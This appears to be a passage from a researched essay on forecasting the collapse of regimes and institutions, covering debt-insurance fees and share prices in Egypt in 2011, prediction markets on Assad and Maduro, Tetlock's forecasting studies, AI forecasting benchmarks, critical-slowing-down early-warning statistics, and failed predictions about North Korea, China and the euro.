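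The figures below show how Egypt's fee then changed. The figure for 28 January comes from Emirates 24/7, the peak from *Sovereign risk rises again as Egypt violence worsens*, and the last two from *Egyptian risk perception up again as Mubarak steps down*.

| Date in 2011 | Fee (basis points) | Implied yearly chance of default | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 237 | 4.0% | Protests in Tunisia |
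| About 18 January | 307.5 | 5.1% | Ben Ali has fled Tunisia |
| 28 January | 405 | 6.8% | Mass protests in Egypt |
| 31 January | 433 | 7.2% | Peak |
| 10 February | 339 | 5.7% | The day before Mubarak resigned |
| 11 February, 4 p.m. in London | 364 | 6.1% | Shortly before the resignation |

The rise by 18 January counts somewhat in the market's favor, because it came a week before the first big protest in Cairo. But it was hardly specific to Egypt. Morocco's fee rose from 125 to 159 over the same period and reached 203 by 28 January, yet its king stayed in power.

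In early February the fee for insuring Egypt's debt was a poor guide to Mubarak's future. The National's *Egypt debt insurance costs down as fears ease* reported that the fee had fallen 100 basis points in one day and took this as a sign that investors were less worried about the crisis, shortly before Mubarak lost power. Investors may have been right that Egypt would keep paying its debts whoever ruled it, but anyone using the fee to judge the president's chances would have thought he was becoming safer.

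### Reacting to protest and anticipating it

Share prices can come closer to measuring a regime's prospects, because some companies depend on their connections in government. In *The Power of the Street*, Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun (2017) studied 177 companies on the Egyptian stock exchange. They classed 22 as connected to Mubarak's party because each had a director or major shareholder on an activists' list of 6,000 prominent party members. They compared these companies' shares with those of unconnected companies, allowing for size, debt, industry and sensitivity to earlier unrest.

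From 25 January to 30 March, the connected companies lost about 13% relative to the others. Investors also reacted to the size of later protests. When 500,000 people filled Tahrir Square, companies connected to whoever was then in power lost about 0.8% relative to unconnected ones.

Investors showed no sign of anticipating the protests. Acemoglu and colleagues examined seven periods of eight trading days before 25 January and found no significant relative fall in share prices in any of them. They also found none when Ben Ali fled Tunisia, although by then Egyptians had seen that an Arab ruler could be forced out. Twitter activity predicted the protests, but share prices did not respond to it directly. Some useful information was therefore public before investors acted on it.

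However, the test could have missed a modest rise in concern. If Mubarak's fall changed the value of these shares by about 13%, a rise of ten percentage points in its perceived probability would have moved their prices by only about 1.3%. In one of the study's later three-day windows, the margin of error was more than two percentage points either way. The results therefore suggest that investors did not expect the revolution, though a few may have begun to worry.

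Investors also misjudged what would follow. The army was back in power by July 2013. Acemoglu told MIT News (*Street signs*) that someone with perfect foresight would have sold shares in the party's companies and bought shares in the army's.

Most of the 13% fall also came too late to warn anyone. The exchange closed after the first days of protest and did not reopen until 23 March, nearly six weeks after Mubarak resigned. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914 and stayed closed until January 1915. Markets often shut when a crisis becomes severe, so prices may be unavailable when forecasters most need them.

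### Betting on a leader's fall

Prediction markets avoid the gap between default and collapse because traders bet on the event itself. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 13 cents therefore implies a chance of about 13%, ignoring fees and the cost of tying up money.

| Event | When the forecast was made | Chance given |
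|---|---|---|
| Assad loses power by the end of 2024 | About 29 November 2024 (Polymarket) | Roughly 5% |
| Assad is not president on 31 December 2024 | 5–6 December 2024 (Metaculus) | 30% |
| Maduro loses power by 31 January 2026 | Evening of 2 January 2026 (Polymarket) | About 6% |

The first figure is the least certain. Wolinsky's *Betting on Assad's Fall* describes a twentyfold return within days on a bet against the Syrian president, which implies a price of about 5 cents just after rebels had taken most of Aleppo. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, lists $10 million of trading in the contract by 3,493 traders.

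A week later, *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024) opened on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without betting. The 29 forecasters gave him a 70% chance of still being president. The rebels took Hama on the day the question opened and entered Damascus three days later. The forecasters had thought Assad more likely to stay than fall, but a 30% chance of collapse within a month was still a useful warning. Under the cost-loss rule, it would have justified evacuating an embassy if doing so cost less than 30% of the loss it would prevent.

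US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The evening before, his odds of losing power by the end of the month were about 6% on Polymarket, according to CoinGape, a trade publication. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) reported that Kalshi contracts on him leaving office before February were priced at around 13 cents, which implies odds of about 13%. The two sites' odds differed by a factor of about two on nearly the same event.

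A low monthly risk can amount to a high yearly one. A constant 6% monthly risk of losing power would mean a 52% chance of losing it within a year. Traders may well have thought Maduro was in serious danger without knowing when he would fall, as US analysts had with Gorbachev. They also had to forecast a secret decision by another government. Maduro's vice-president then took over, which shows that a contract on a leader's removal can pay out while much of the regime survives.

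During the raid the price changed quickly but erratically. Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster* reports that traders gave Maduro's removal even odds at 1:45 a.m. and a two-thirds chance soon after 2 a.m. By 4:10 a.m. they again thought he would probably stay. About ten minutes later, around the time President Donald Trump announced the capture, the chance of his removal jumped to 95.5%.

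At least one trader may have known more. According to Michigan Public's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026), someone made more than $400,000 by betting $32,000 on Maduro's fall hours before Trump ordered the operation. Fortune (2026) reported that the account was less than a week old and had bet only on Maduro's removal and a US war with Venezuela. In theory, insiders' bets move the price and so reveal what they know. Here the price stayed low, so the account's behaviour would have been a better clue than the price, though a reckless gambler might have behaved the same way.

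These cases drew attention because the leaders fell, so we can't judge the markets' general accuracy from them without also looking at contracts on leaders who survived. Very low prices are also hard to interpret. According to Struct, Polymarket traders in June 2026 put the chance that Iran's regime would fall by the end of the month at about 1%, on a contract with $66.4 million of trading. Someone who thought the true chance was 0.1% had little incentive to correct the price, because betting that the regime would survive could earn only about one cent per dollar.

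### What Tetlock measured

The psychologist Philip Tetlock kept the kind of complete record that prediction markets on regimes still lack. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about 82,000 forecasts that 284 experts made from the 1980s to 2003. Tetlock typically asked them for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth staying about the same, rising or falling.

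On average, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did barely better than well-read people from other fields. The experts were also overconfident. Roughly 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they considered nearly certain did not.

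Among the experts Tetlock studied, those who explained most things with one big theory forecast worst, particularly on long-range questions in their own field. Those who combined several ideas and doubted themselves did better. The experts with one big theory made bolder forecasts, so they were sometimes right about upheavals that cautious experts missed, but they also raised more false alarms. Experts whose forecasts had failed often told Tetlock that they had been wrong only about the timing, but a warning can lose most of its value if its timing is wrong.

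From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament to find better forecasting methods, with about 500 questions on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. A short course in probability and working in teams each made the volunteers more accurate. When the project averaged their forecasts, it gave more weight to people with good records. It also moved the average further from 50%, because each volunteer had only part of the available information. The project grouped the best 2% into teams of "superforecasters". Most of them remained very accurate the next year, so their success was not mainly luck.

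In one comparison, the project's best method scored about a third better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified material. Much of that gap seems to have come from how the project combined its forecasts, so the result is weak evidence that amateurs know more than analysts.

### From months to decades

Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. Forecasters could update their answers as news arrived and soon learned whether they had been right. Over longer periods they lose both advantages, and Tetlock had found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

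Skill is also harder to detect when events are rare. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, and one forecaster always says 60% while another says 70%. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Now suppose the true chance of collapse is 2% a year, and the forecasters say 1% and 2%. The first forecast is half the true chance, but the average lead is only 0.0001, and it takes about 3,100 country-years to reach the same threshold. That is nearly twenty years of forecasts for 160 countries, even if collapses were independent.

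In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament that asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity up to 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups' estimates were too low, but one question is not enough to settle which group is right about 2100. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of the long-range risks,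 so we cannot use the short-range scores to decide whose long-range estimates to trust.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have been catching up quickly with human forecasters on short questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the language model GPT-4 forecast less well than human experts in 2023, but that by 2024 a system that could search for news was approaching the accuracy of a human crowd. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports 2024 scores on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The best language model scored 0.136 alone and 0.122 when given a crowd's forecast, about the same as the general public's 0.121.

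By October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 on a difficulty-adjusted scale where lower is better. Extrapolating the trend, the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend has held, the best systems are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters on such questions.

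Market prices are also hard to beat. *Foresight Arena* estimates that an AI system could beat the prices of busy Polymarket contracts by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score, because those prices are already close to the true frequencies. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with simple base rates and with each other on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, since a low Brier score alone can come from easy questions. A model may also have learned the answers to settled questions in training.

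AI systems are hard to test on past collapses because their training data includes accounts of the fall of the Soviet Union and of Mubarak. They could forecast the risk for every country each month at little cost, which no panel of superforecasters could do for long. But making more forecasts does not produce more collapses to score them against, so evidence of the systems' skill at predicting new ones will accumulate as slowly as it does for people.

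## Statistical signs that a system is losing resilience

Most of the methods so far rely on data from earlier collapses, which is scarce where collapses are rare. Ecologists have developed one that needs only the system's own history. They measure how quickly a lake or a fish stock recovers from small disturbances, and treat slower recovery as a sign that the system is losing resilience, the ability to return to normal. If this also worked for institutions, it would be valuable for forecasting gradual disempowerment, which has no past cases to learn from.

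### A ball in a flattening bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl quickly rolls back after a tap. If the bowl slowly flattens, the ball still sits at the bottom and looks as stable as before, but it takes longer to return after each tap. Eventually one side is so low that a light tap sends the ball out for good. The slower recovery before this kind of tipping point is called critical slowing down.

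If the taps never stop, a ball that recovers more slowly stays closer to where it was a moment earlier, because it has rolled back less in between. It also wanders further from the bottom, because more of each tap's effect remains when the next one comes.

A simple linear model puts numbers on both effects. Suppose that a disturbance decays at rate λ per period while random shocks of size σ keep arriving. After one period a fraction e^(−λ) of the disturbance remains, and this is also the correlation between readings one period apart. The shocks add σ² to the variance each period and the decay removes 2λ times the variance, so the two balance when

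variance = σ² / 2λ.

As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold.

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn this into a forecast. In the standard case, conditions worsen steadily until the system's resting state disappears, and near that point λ² falls in a straight line towards zero. If λ fell from 1 to 0.8 in ten years, λ² fell from 1 to 0.64 and would reach zero in about 18 more years. The table applies this rule to the whole approach to that point. Its last column gives roughly how many readings are needed at the start, and again at the later stage, for the rise in correlation to be twice its standard error.

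| λ | Correlation | Variance (σ = 1) | Share of the time still left | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 100% | – |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 64% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 25% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 4% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5 | 1% | 15 |

The signal is easy to detect only when it is nearly too late. By the time the correlation reaches 0.90, 99% of the time before collapse has passed. Detecting the change while most of that time remains takes about 1,000 readings at each stage, which is 83 years of monthly polling. Polling more often helps only up to a point, because readings much closer together than the recovery time mostly repeat one another.

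Variance is also ambiguous because it quadruples when the shocks double in size, even if the system is as resilient as before. The correlation doesn't change in that case, so it is the more specific sign of slowing.

### Drones and beehives

The method has worked fairly well on a small four-rotor drone. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) damaged the drone's propellers. "Loss of control" here means that the drone's controller can no longer keep it stable. With 30% damage to one blade, the drone regularly shot upwards out of control. With 15% damage, it sometimes did so in demanding manoeuvres, and with 10% it flew almost exactly like an undamaged drone.

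The researchers made 247 drone flights of about a minute each, at 0%, 10% or 15% damage, and measured the correlation between successive readings of rotor speed. The typical correlation for a rotor was higher on a damaged drone than on an undamaged one in 59% of comparisons at 10% damage and 76% at 15% (AUCs of 0.59 and 0.76). The lighter damage was therefore detectable across many flights but hard to recognise in any single one.

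All 247 flights ended safely, so the experiment links the signal to damage, not to crashes. Van Beers and colleagues note that the signal can't be used to tell what is wrong or how close the drone is to the threshold. It also needs a healthy baseline, because a drone that was nearly unstable when new would look normal.

The drone has an advantage over most natural systems because it recovers within a fraction of a second. Honey bees recover much more slowly. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperature readings taken every 20 minutes in ten Italian hives from August to November 2018. Four of the five colonies left infested with a parasitic mite collapsed, while all five treated colonies survived.

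In mathematical models of a colony, bees recover more slowly as the colony nears collapse. Variance and correlation often rose in the real hives, but they rose in healthy hives too, as the AUCs show.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives are too few to distinguish most of these scores from guessing, so the simulations are stronger evidence. As the simulated bees' death rate rose, λ fell only from 0.078 to 0.056 per day. By the formula above, this raises the correlation between one day and the next from 0.925 to 0.946. A disturbance in such a colony takes 13 to 18 days to fade by about two-thirds, so a year contains only 20 to 30 recoveries, and taking the temperature more often doesn't add any. A year of data at each death rate gave no lasting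 signal. A reliable signal took about 1,600 days of data at each rate, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

The plain average was the best indicator, though not a good one. In these models a colony shrinks steadily before it dies, so a beekeeper can learn more from its size than from fluctuations in its temperature. Lakes are one of the method's standard examples, but *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* found that the signals were of limited use there.

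### Crashes without slowing

Financial markets produce the long, frequent records that beehives lack, but the expected signal is still often missing. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined three American and two European stock indices before major crashes, including those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. The correlation between successive days hardly rose before any of the crashes, but the variance rose strongly. In the linear model, growing shocks would produce this pattern without any loss of resilience.

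They also checked how often rising variance would have raised a false alarm. In 115 years of the Dow Jones index they found 16 alarms and matched nine of them to a crisis, a precision of 56%. That is higher than the 40% for credit booms, but they were generous in what they counted as a match. One of the nine alarms came three years before the 1929 crash, and another was matched to a crisis in Israel in 1983. If those two are counted as false alarms, the precision falls to 44%. By the dates they list, the alarm was on for about 22 of the 115 years, including almost five years around the dot-com crash, so it is little help in predicting when a crisis will come.

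Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examines seven crashes in bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. Traders in this market borrow heavily, and when the price falls far enough the exchange sells their positions, which pushes the price down further and forces more sales. Before five of the crashes, the correlation in the price rose in most of the 39 ways of processing the data. It rose in hardly any of them before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs. One of these, in October 2025, was the largest on record and wiped out more than $19 billion of positions. The correlation did rise before a third tariff crash, in April 2025, when traders had known the date of the announcement in advance.

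The pattern makes sense, but Garcia Seuma found it in only seven events and presents it as a hypothesis. The five hits are hard to interpret without knowing how often the price signal appears when no crash follows. Only the variance of the balance between buyers and sellers behaved the same way in every event with data, and it fell, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Garcia Seuma compared this fall with 300 ordinary moments and concluded that it was real but too weak to warn of any single crash.

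The theory allows for collapses of this kind. In noise-induced tipping, a large shock, or an unlucky run of small ones, pushes a system out of its stable state even though it has lost no resilience, so its recovery from disturbances need not slow beforehand. The American raid that removed Maduro was such a shock, and no statistic on Venezuela's recovery from its own troubles could have revealed it.

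In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow. Suppose the bowl keeps its shape but slides sideways at speed v. The ball trails the lowest point by a distance of v/λ, where λ is the recovery rate, and goes over the rim if the rim is closer than that. With λ at 1 and the rim 2 units away, the ball stays in at any speed below 2 and goes over at any speed above it. Because λ stays at 1 throughout, recovery doesn't slow before the ball goes over, so this warning sign never appears. Similarly, an institution could survive a large change spread over thirty years but fail if the same change happened in three.

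One collapse can also speed up the next. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system that tips and pushes a faster one towards its own tipping point. There was often good warning before the slow system tipped, but warning for the fast system tended to last only as long as the slow one took to tip. Egypt may have been in a similar position in 2011, when the first mass protest in Cairo came 11 days after Ben Ali fled Tunisia.

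### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

The most striking successes have come from studies of past societies. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) describes research by Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan on population trends in Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. In seven of nine regional records, both correlation and variance rose before the population collapsed. According to IFLScience, the population of the Paris basin crashed about 6,225 years ago, and warning signs had appeared about 575 and 75 years earlier.

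No census exists for the period, so Downey and colleagues estimated population by adding up radiocarbon dates from archaeological finds. Each date is uncertain, often by decades or more, which spreads a find over many years and makes the estimates for neighbouring years more alike. They concluded from simulations that this uncertainty was unlikely to explain the pattern, but the method of adding up dates remains disputed.

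*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used much better data. Tree rings in old beams from the American Southwest give the exact year people felled each tree, so the researchers could count the trees felled for building each year from about AD 500 to 1300. Building collapsed five times, as people abandoned old settlements and styles. Before four of these collapses, the correlation between the number of trees felled in one year and the next had risen for decades. The researchers estimated a 0.4% probability that so many strong trends would arise by chance. The exception was the last collapse, when the remaining farmers left the region as the climate severely worsened. The researchers attribute that collapse to outside pressures, which is plausible, but that part of the record is also too short to show a clear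 trend.

Both studies began with collapses that had already happened. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that selecting cases this way can create a warning signal where none existed. In the prosecutor's fallacy, a prosecutor shows that an innocent person would very rarely match the evidence, and concludes that a defendant who matches is very unlikely to be innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people may match. Treating a warning signal's hit rate (the share of collapses it precedes) as its precision (the share of warnings that are followed by collapse) is the same mistake.

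Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations in constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 died out by chance. The researchers then analysed those 266 as if they were historical cases, using only data from before each population crossed the fatal threshold. Many showed rising correlation and variance, much more so than the populations overall. To die out by chance, a population has to take a quick run of steps in the wrong direction, and in a moving window that run looks like slow recovery. Until the run began, these populations were no closer to extinction than the survivors.

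Here the fall itself produced the signal, so the problem goes beyond leaving out the survivors. Scheffer and colleagues excluded the collapses from their data and compared the Pueblo record with 1,000 randomised series, but those series did not have to end in a collapse, so the test does not remove the bias. A rise lasting decades is harder to blame on a short run of bad luck, so the Pueblo result is still some evidence of lost resilience. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 populations, and this method raised no false alarms.

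Experiments avoid the bias because researchers can observe every case, whatever its outcome. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports slowing beforehand in 88.2% of students who dropped out, but this hit rate doesn't measure how often slowing also occurred in students who stayed.

### What a social indicator would need

Scheffer and colleagues also describe how public opinion could slow down before it tips. In their model, the average attitude A runs from −1, when everyone is content, to +1, when everyone wants change:

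A(t) = tanh(P + c × A(t−1) + shock).

P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps A between −1 and +1. Near a stable point, the correlation between one year and the next is 4cs(1 − s), where s is the share of people who want change. If c is 1.5, the correlation is 0.29 when 5% want change, 0.54 at 10% and 0.77 at 15%. At about 21%, the correlation reaches 1 and opinion jumps to about 96% in favour of change. In principle, a pollster could detect the approaching jump while four-fifths of the public still supported the existing order.

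In Kuran's imaginary societies, however, public opposition stayed at zero until the revolution, so a pollster who recorded only public statements would find nothing to measure. Even anonymous polls have a sampling error, which is about one percentage point when 10% of 1,000 respondents want change. This error varies randomly from poll to poll, which hides small movements in opinion and lowers the correlation between successive polls.

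For the method to work on an institution, several conditions would have to hold:

- The institution has a normal level to which it returns, and some feedback that could carry it away for good. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that some abrupt shifts come without slowing, and some slowing comes without a shift.
- Conditions worsen slowly compared with the time it takes to recover. A ministry that gets over a scandal in a month could provide 120 recoveries in ten years, but one that takes a year could provide only ten.
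- The indicator follows whatever is recovering, and nobody changes its definition or stops collecting it, as the American command did with its count of Afghan districts.
- Someone measures the size of the shocks separately, so that a rougher decade does not look like a weaker institution.
- There are records from a healthy period and from similar institutions that survived, which give a false-alarm rate.
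- People don't change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. *Below the Surface* (2026), which proposes to study the resilience of science in this way, lists this among the main difficulties, together with high false-alarm rates.

When the historical record is too short, researchers can sometimes compare many parts of a system, such as a country's provinces, at a single moment. The variance across the parts should grow as the system nears a tipping point. Masuda (2026) explains in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* why this often fails on irregular networks. The parts differ even when the system is healthy, and those differences can shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to resilience. Subtracting each part's healthy baseline helps, but this again requires records from before the system began losing resilience.

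Banks probably come closest to meeting these conditions, since they can track deposits daily and thousands of them have survived for comparison. But Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew a quarter of their money in one day, too fast for a slow trend to develop during the run. Governments are much harder to study this way, because an election every four years gives only 25 readings in a century.

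## What separated the collapses that were foreseen from those that were missed

Most of the institutions discussed so far did collapse, so their history can show why some warnings came too late but not why other warnings were false. The predicted collapses of North Korea, China and the euro are the best-known recent examples of ones that have not happened. Any explanation of why forecasters succeed or fail has to fit these cases too.

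### North Korea

In June 1990 the economist Nicholas Eberstadt published an essay called "The Coming Collapse of North Korea". The country soon lost the Soviet bloc's aid and subsidised trade. Its imports fell from nearly $3 billion in 1990 to less than $1.2 billion in 1998, and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million. Eberstadt thought the economy was heading for collapse, by which he meant that people could no longer trade their work for food.

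Many specialists were just as gloomy about North Korea. The CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998) reports that a panel of academics, former policymakers, and military and intelligence officers gave estimates of how long the country could muddle through that ranged from two years to ten. Most doubted that it could go on deteriorating for more than five. The CIA presented these views as an aid to planning, not as a prediction. Wampler's *North Korea's Collapse?* (2006) summarised them more strongly, as a conclusion that the country would probably collapse within five years.

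The panel had also listed most of what kept the regime going. Nobody in Pyongyang seemed able to threaten its leader, Kim Jong Il. China was determined to prevent a collapse, and South Korea feared the cost of absorbing the North. Panelists thought North Korea needed only about $300 million more a year in hard currency, and that it could get help by making its neighbours fear the consequences of its collapse.

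In a 2004 article for the Hoover Institution, Eberstadt used the statistics of North Korea's trading partners to work out how the regime had paid for its survival. The country's trade deficit rose from under $600 million a year during the famine to about $1.2 billion a year in 2000–03, and other governments covered much of the gap. The United States gave just over $1 billion in food, fuel and medical supplies between 1996 and 2002. South Korean officials secretly sent up to $500 million before a summit in June 2000. Arms sales, drug trafficking and counterfeiting brought in more. Eberstadt concedes that nobody can know whether the regime would have fallen without the aid.

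The expectation of collapse had meanwhile influenced policy. The Diplomat (2017) cites reports that President Bill Clinton agreed to a nuclear deal with North Korea in 1994 largely because he thought the regime was close to collapse. It is easier to make a promise that falls due in ten years if you expect the other side to be gone by then.

When Kim Jong Il died in December 2011, the Korea specialist Victor Cha predicted that the North Korean regime would last only weeks or months (Burton 2021, *Kim Jong-un's decade in power*). Kim's son has now ruled for almost fifteen years.

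### China

Gordon Chang was more specific about causes when he wrote in *Chang's Reply* (2001) that he expected Communist rule in China to end "within a decade and maybe within five years". He argued that joining the World Trade Organization would expose Chinese companies to competition that many could not survive, that hidden debts would strain the budget, and that the party had never managed a smooth change of leaders. He also argued, much as Kuran had, that apparent support for the party meant little, and added that text messages could gather a crowd as suddenly as they had in the Philippines earlier that year.

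Events soon tested two of these claims. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its economy grew faster. Hu Jintao took over the party in November 2002, and *Authoritarian Resilience* (Nathan, 2003) called the succession the most orderly in the country's modern history. Chang kept to the forecast for nine more years. In a December 2011 article, he admitted that it had failed, moved the date to 2012 and added "Bet on it". Sinocism's *China Readings for December 30th* quotes the article.

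Nathan had also expected the regime to fall after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. He gave four reasons why it had not: predictable successions, promotion more by merit than by faction, a clearer division of work among officials, and institutions through which citizens could take part or complain. He also cited a 1993 survey in which 94% of respondents agreed that people should trust and obey the government, but this is weak evidence because people hiding their discontent would have given the same answer. Predictable succession now looks less important, since the regime has lasted even though Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. Rising living standards, which Nathan mentions more briefly, may explain as much as any of the four. Wu (2002) had a simpler explanation, that people put up with the regime because they saw no alternative.

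In 2015 the China scholar David Shambaugh wrote that the endgame of Communist rule had begun, but he did not say when it would end. The Lowy Institute's *Shambaugh's China disaster scenario examined* responded by repeating an economist's advice to always predict disaster, because if it doesn't happen you can say that people heeded your warning. Gordon Chang's forecast of collapse did include a date, so we can tell that it failed.

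The Soviet collapse in 1991 may have helped the Chinese and North Korean regimes survive. *Saving Socialism* (Young, 2026) describes how both governments studied it for lessons, although China went on opening its economy while North Korea stayed closed. Forecasters who reasoned from the Soviet case were therefore predicting the fate of rulers who knew the same case and were trying to avoid repeating it.

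### The euro

The euro is a useful case, although it is a currency rather than a state or a bank, because some forecasters of its breakup gave both dates and probabilities. In February 2012, *Rising Risks of Greek Euro Area Exit*, by the Citigroup economists Buiter and Rahbari (2012), put the chance that Greece would leave within 18 months at 50%, up from 25–30%. Greece had repeatedly failed to carry out reforms promised in return for loans, and its creditors were losing patience. Foreign banks had also cut their lending to Greece by more than 60% since 2009, so its departure would hurt the other members less.

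On 26 July CNNMoney (2012) reported that Buiter now put the chance at 90% and thought early 2013 was the most likely date. He expected the other members to stay. The economist Paul Krugman had written in May that the euro itself could end within months unless Germany changed course. In a July poll by the research group sentix, 73% of investors expected at least one country to leave within a year.

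No country left. A 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.81, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25.

On the day CNNMoney published Buiter's forecast, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, told investors in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". Six weeks later it offered to buy unlimited amounts of bonds from struggling members that accepted its conditions. By January 2013 only 17% of investors in the sentix poll expected an exit (Breidthardt 2013, *Chances of euro zone break up tumble since mid-2102*). A year after the speech, RTÉ reported that the bank had not yet bought any bonds under the programme. The offer alone was enough to reduce fears of an exit, much as the promise of deposit insurance prevents bank runs in the Diamond–Dybvig model.

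Greece stayed in the euro because other governments kept lending to it. The *Financial Times* later reported that Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, had considered letting it leave and decided against this in late summer 2012. Fears of an exit returned in 2015, when 49% of investors surveyed by sentix expected one, according to DW's *Investors expect 'Grexit'*. Greece got another rescue that July and stayed again.

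Fear of a euro breakup helped prompt the European Central Bank to act. In *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, Draghi (2012) argued that the bank could intervene because investors were charging some governments extra interest in case the euro broke up. The forecasts of a breakup may therefore have failed partly because people took them seriously.

### Ten cases side by side

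The table compares these three false alarms with seven collapses. It leaves out cases such as Dhaka in 2024, where there is too little evidence of what outside forecasters expected.

| Case | Did forecasters see the fragility? | Did they get the timing right? | Did anyone act on the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | Not until autumn 1978 | No | Too late |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Yes, in the economy from 1977 | The coup to within days, the breakup not at all | Yes, by hurrying to settle treaties |
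| Yugoslavia, 1991–92 | Yes | Yes, to within months | No |
| Tunisia and Egypt, 2011 | Yes, in general terms | No | Only by ordering a study |
| Kabul, 2021 | Yes | Only about a week ahead | Too late |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Yes, supervisors and some investors did | No | Too slowly |
| Damascus, 2024 | Rarely | No | No |
| *False alarm:* North Korea, 1990s | Yes | No, most of a CIA panel doubted it could last five years | Reportedly, in the 1994 nuclear deal |
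| *False alarm:* China, from 2001 | Yes, but they exaggerated it | No, Chang said by 2011 | No clear sign |
| *False alarm:* the euro, 2012 | Yes | No, Citigroup said within 12 to 18 months | Yes, the European Central Bank did |

Forecasters saw the fragility in most of the collapses and in all of the false alarms. The result for false alarms means little, because nobody would have raised one without seeing or imagining some fragility. The test by Goldstone and colleagues also covered countries that nobody worried about, and it suggests that signs of fragility help identify the countries at risk. But such signs did not show which of the fragile institutions in the table would fall.

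A forecast's accuracy also had little to do with whether anyone acted on it. The best forecast, on Yugoslavia, changed nothing, while two of the false alarms probably affected decisions by governments or central bankers.

### Which explanations survive

Poor information about fundamentals, a common explanation for missed collapses, does not fit the euro. Greece's debts and bond yields were public, and Buiter and Rahbari knew them in detail. The explanation does fit Iran, where analysts had little information and missed the collapse, and Yugoslavia, where they had a lot and foresaw it.

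In the Smithsonian's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, who later co-wrote the study of the Yugoslav estimate, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as the number of Soviet missiles, has an answer that more information can reveal. A mystery has no answer yet because it depends on future interactions among many factors. Whether Greece would leave the euro was a mystery in early 2012, because the people who would decide had not yet done so.

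A mystery has no answer yet, but it can turn into a puzzle, with an answer that others could find, once someone makes a decision and keeps it secret. By the time of the August 1991 coup, the plotters in Moscow had a plan that a spy could have stolen. Other decisions, such as Ben Ali's to flee Tunisia, are carried out too quickly for anyone to discover them first. Draghi's words that calmed the markets may have been another example, since Reuters reported that he had ad-libbed them.

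The explanation that best fits the failures of timing is that the outcome often depended on a few people's choices. Forecasters did badly when the outcome depended on whether the Shah would order a crackdown, whether Draghi and Merkel would support the euro, or whether a few governments would feed North Korea. They did best on Yugoslavia, where the leaders of several republics were already publicly moving apart, so one leader's change of mind was unlikely to save the federation.

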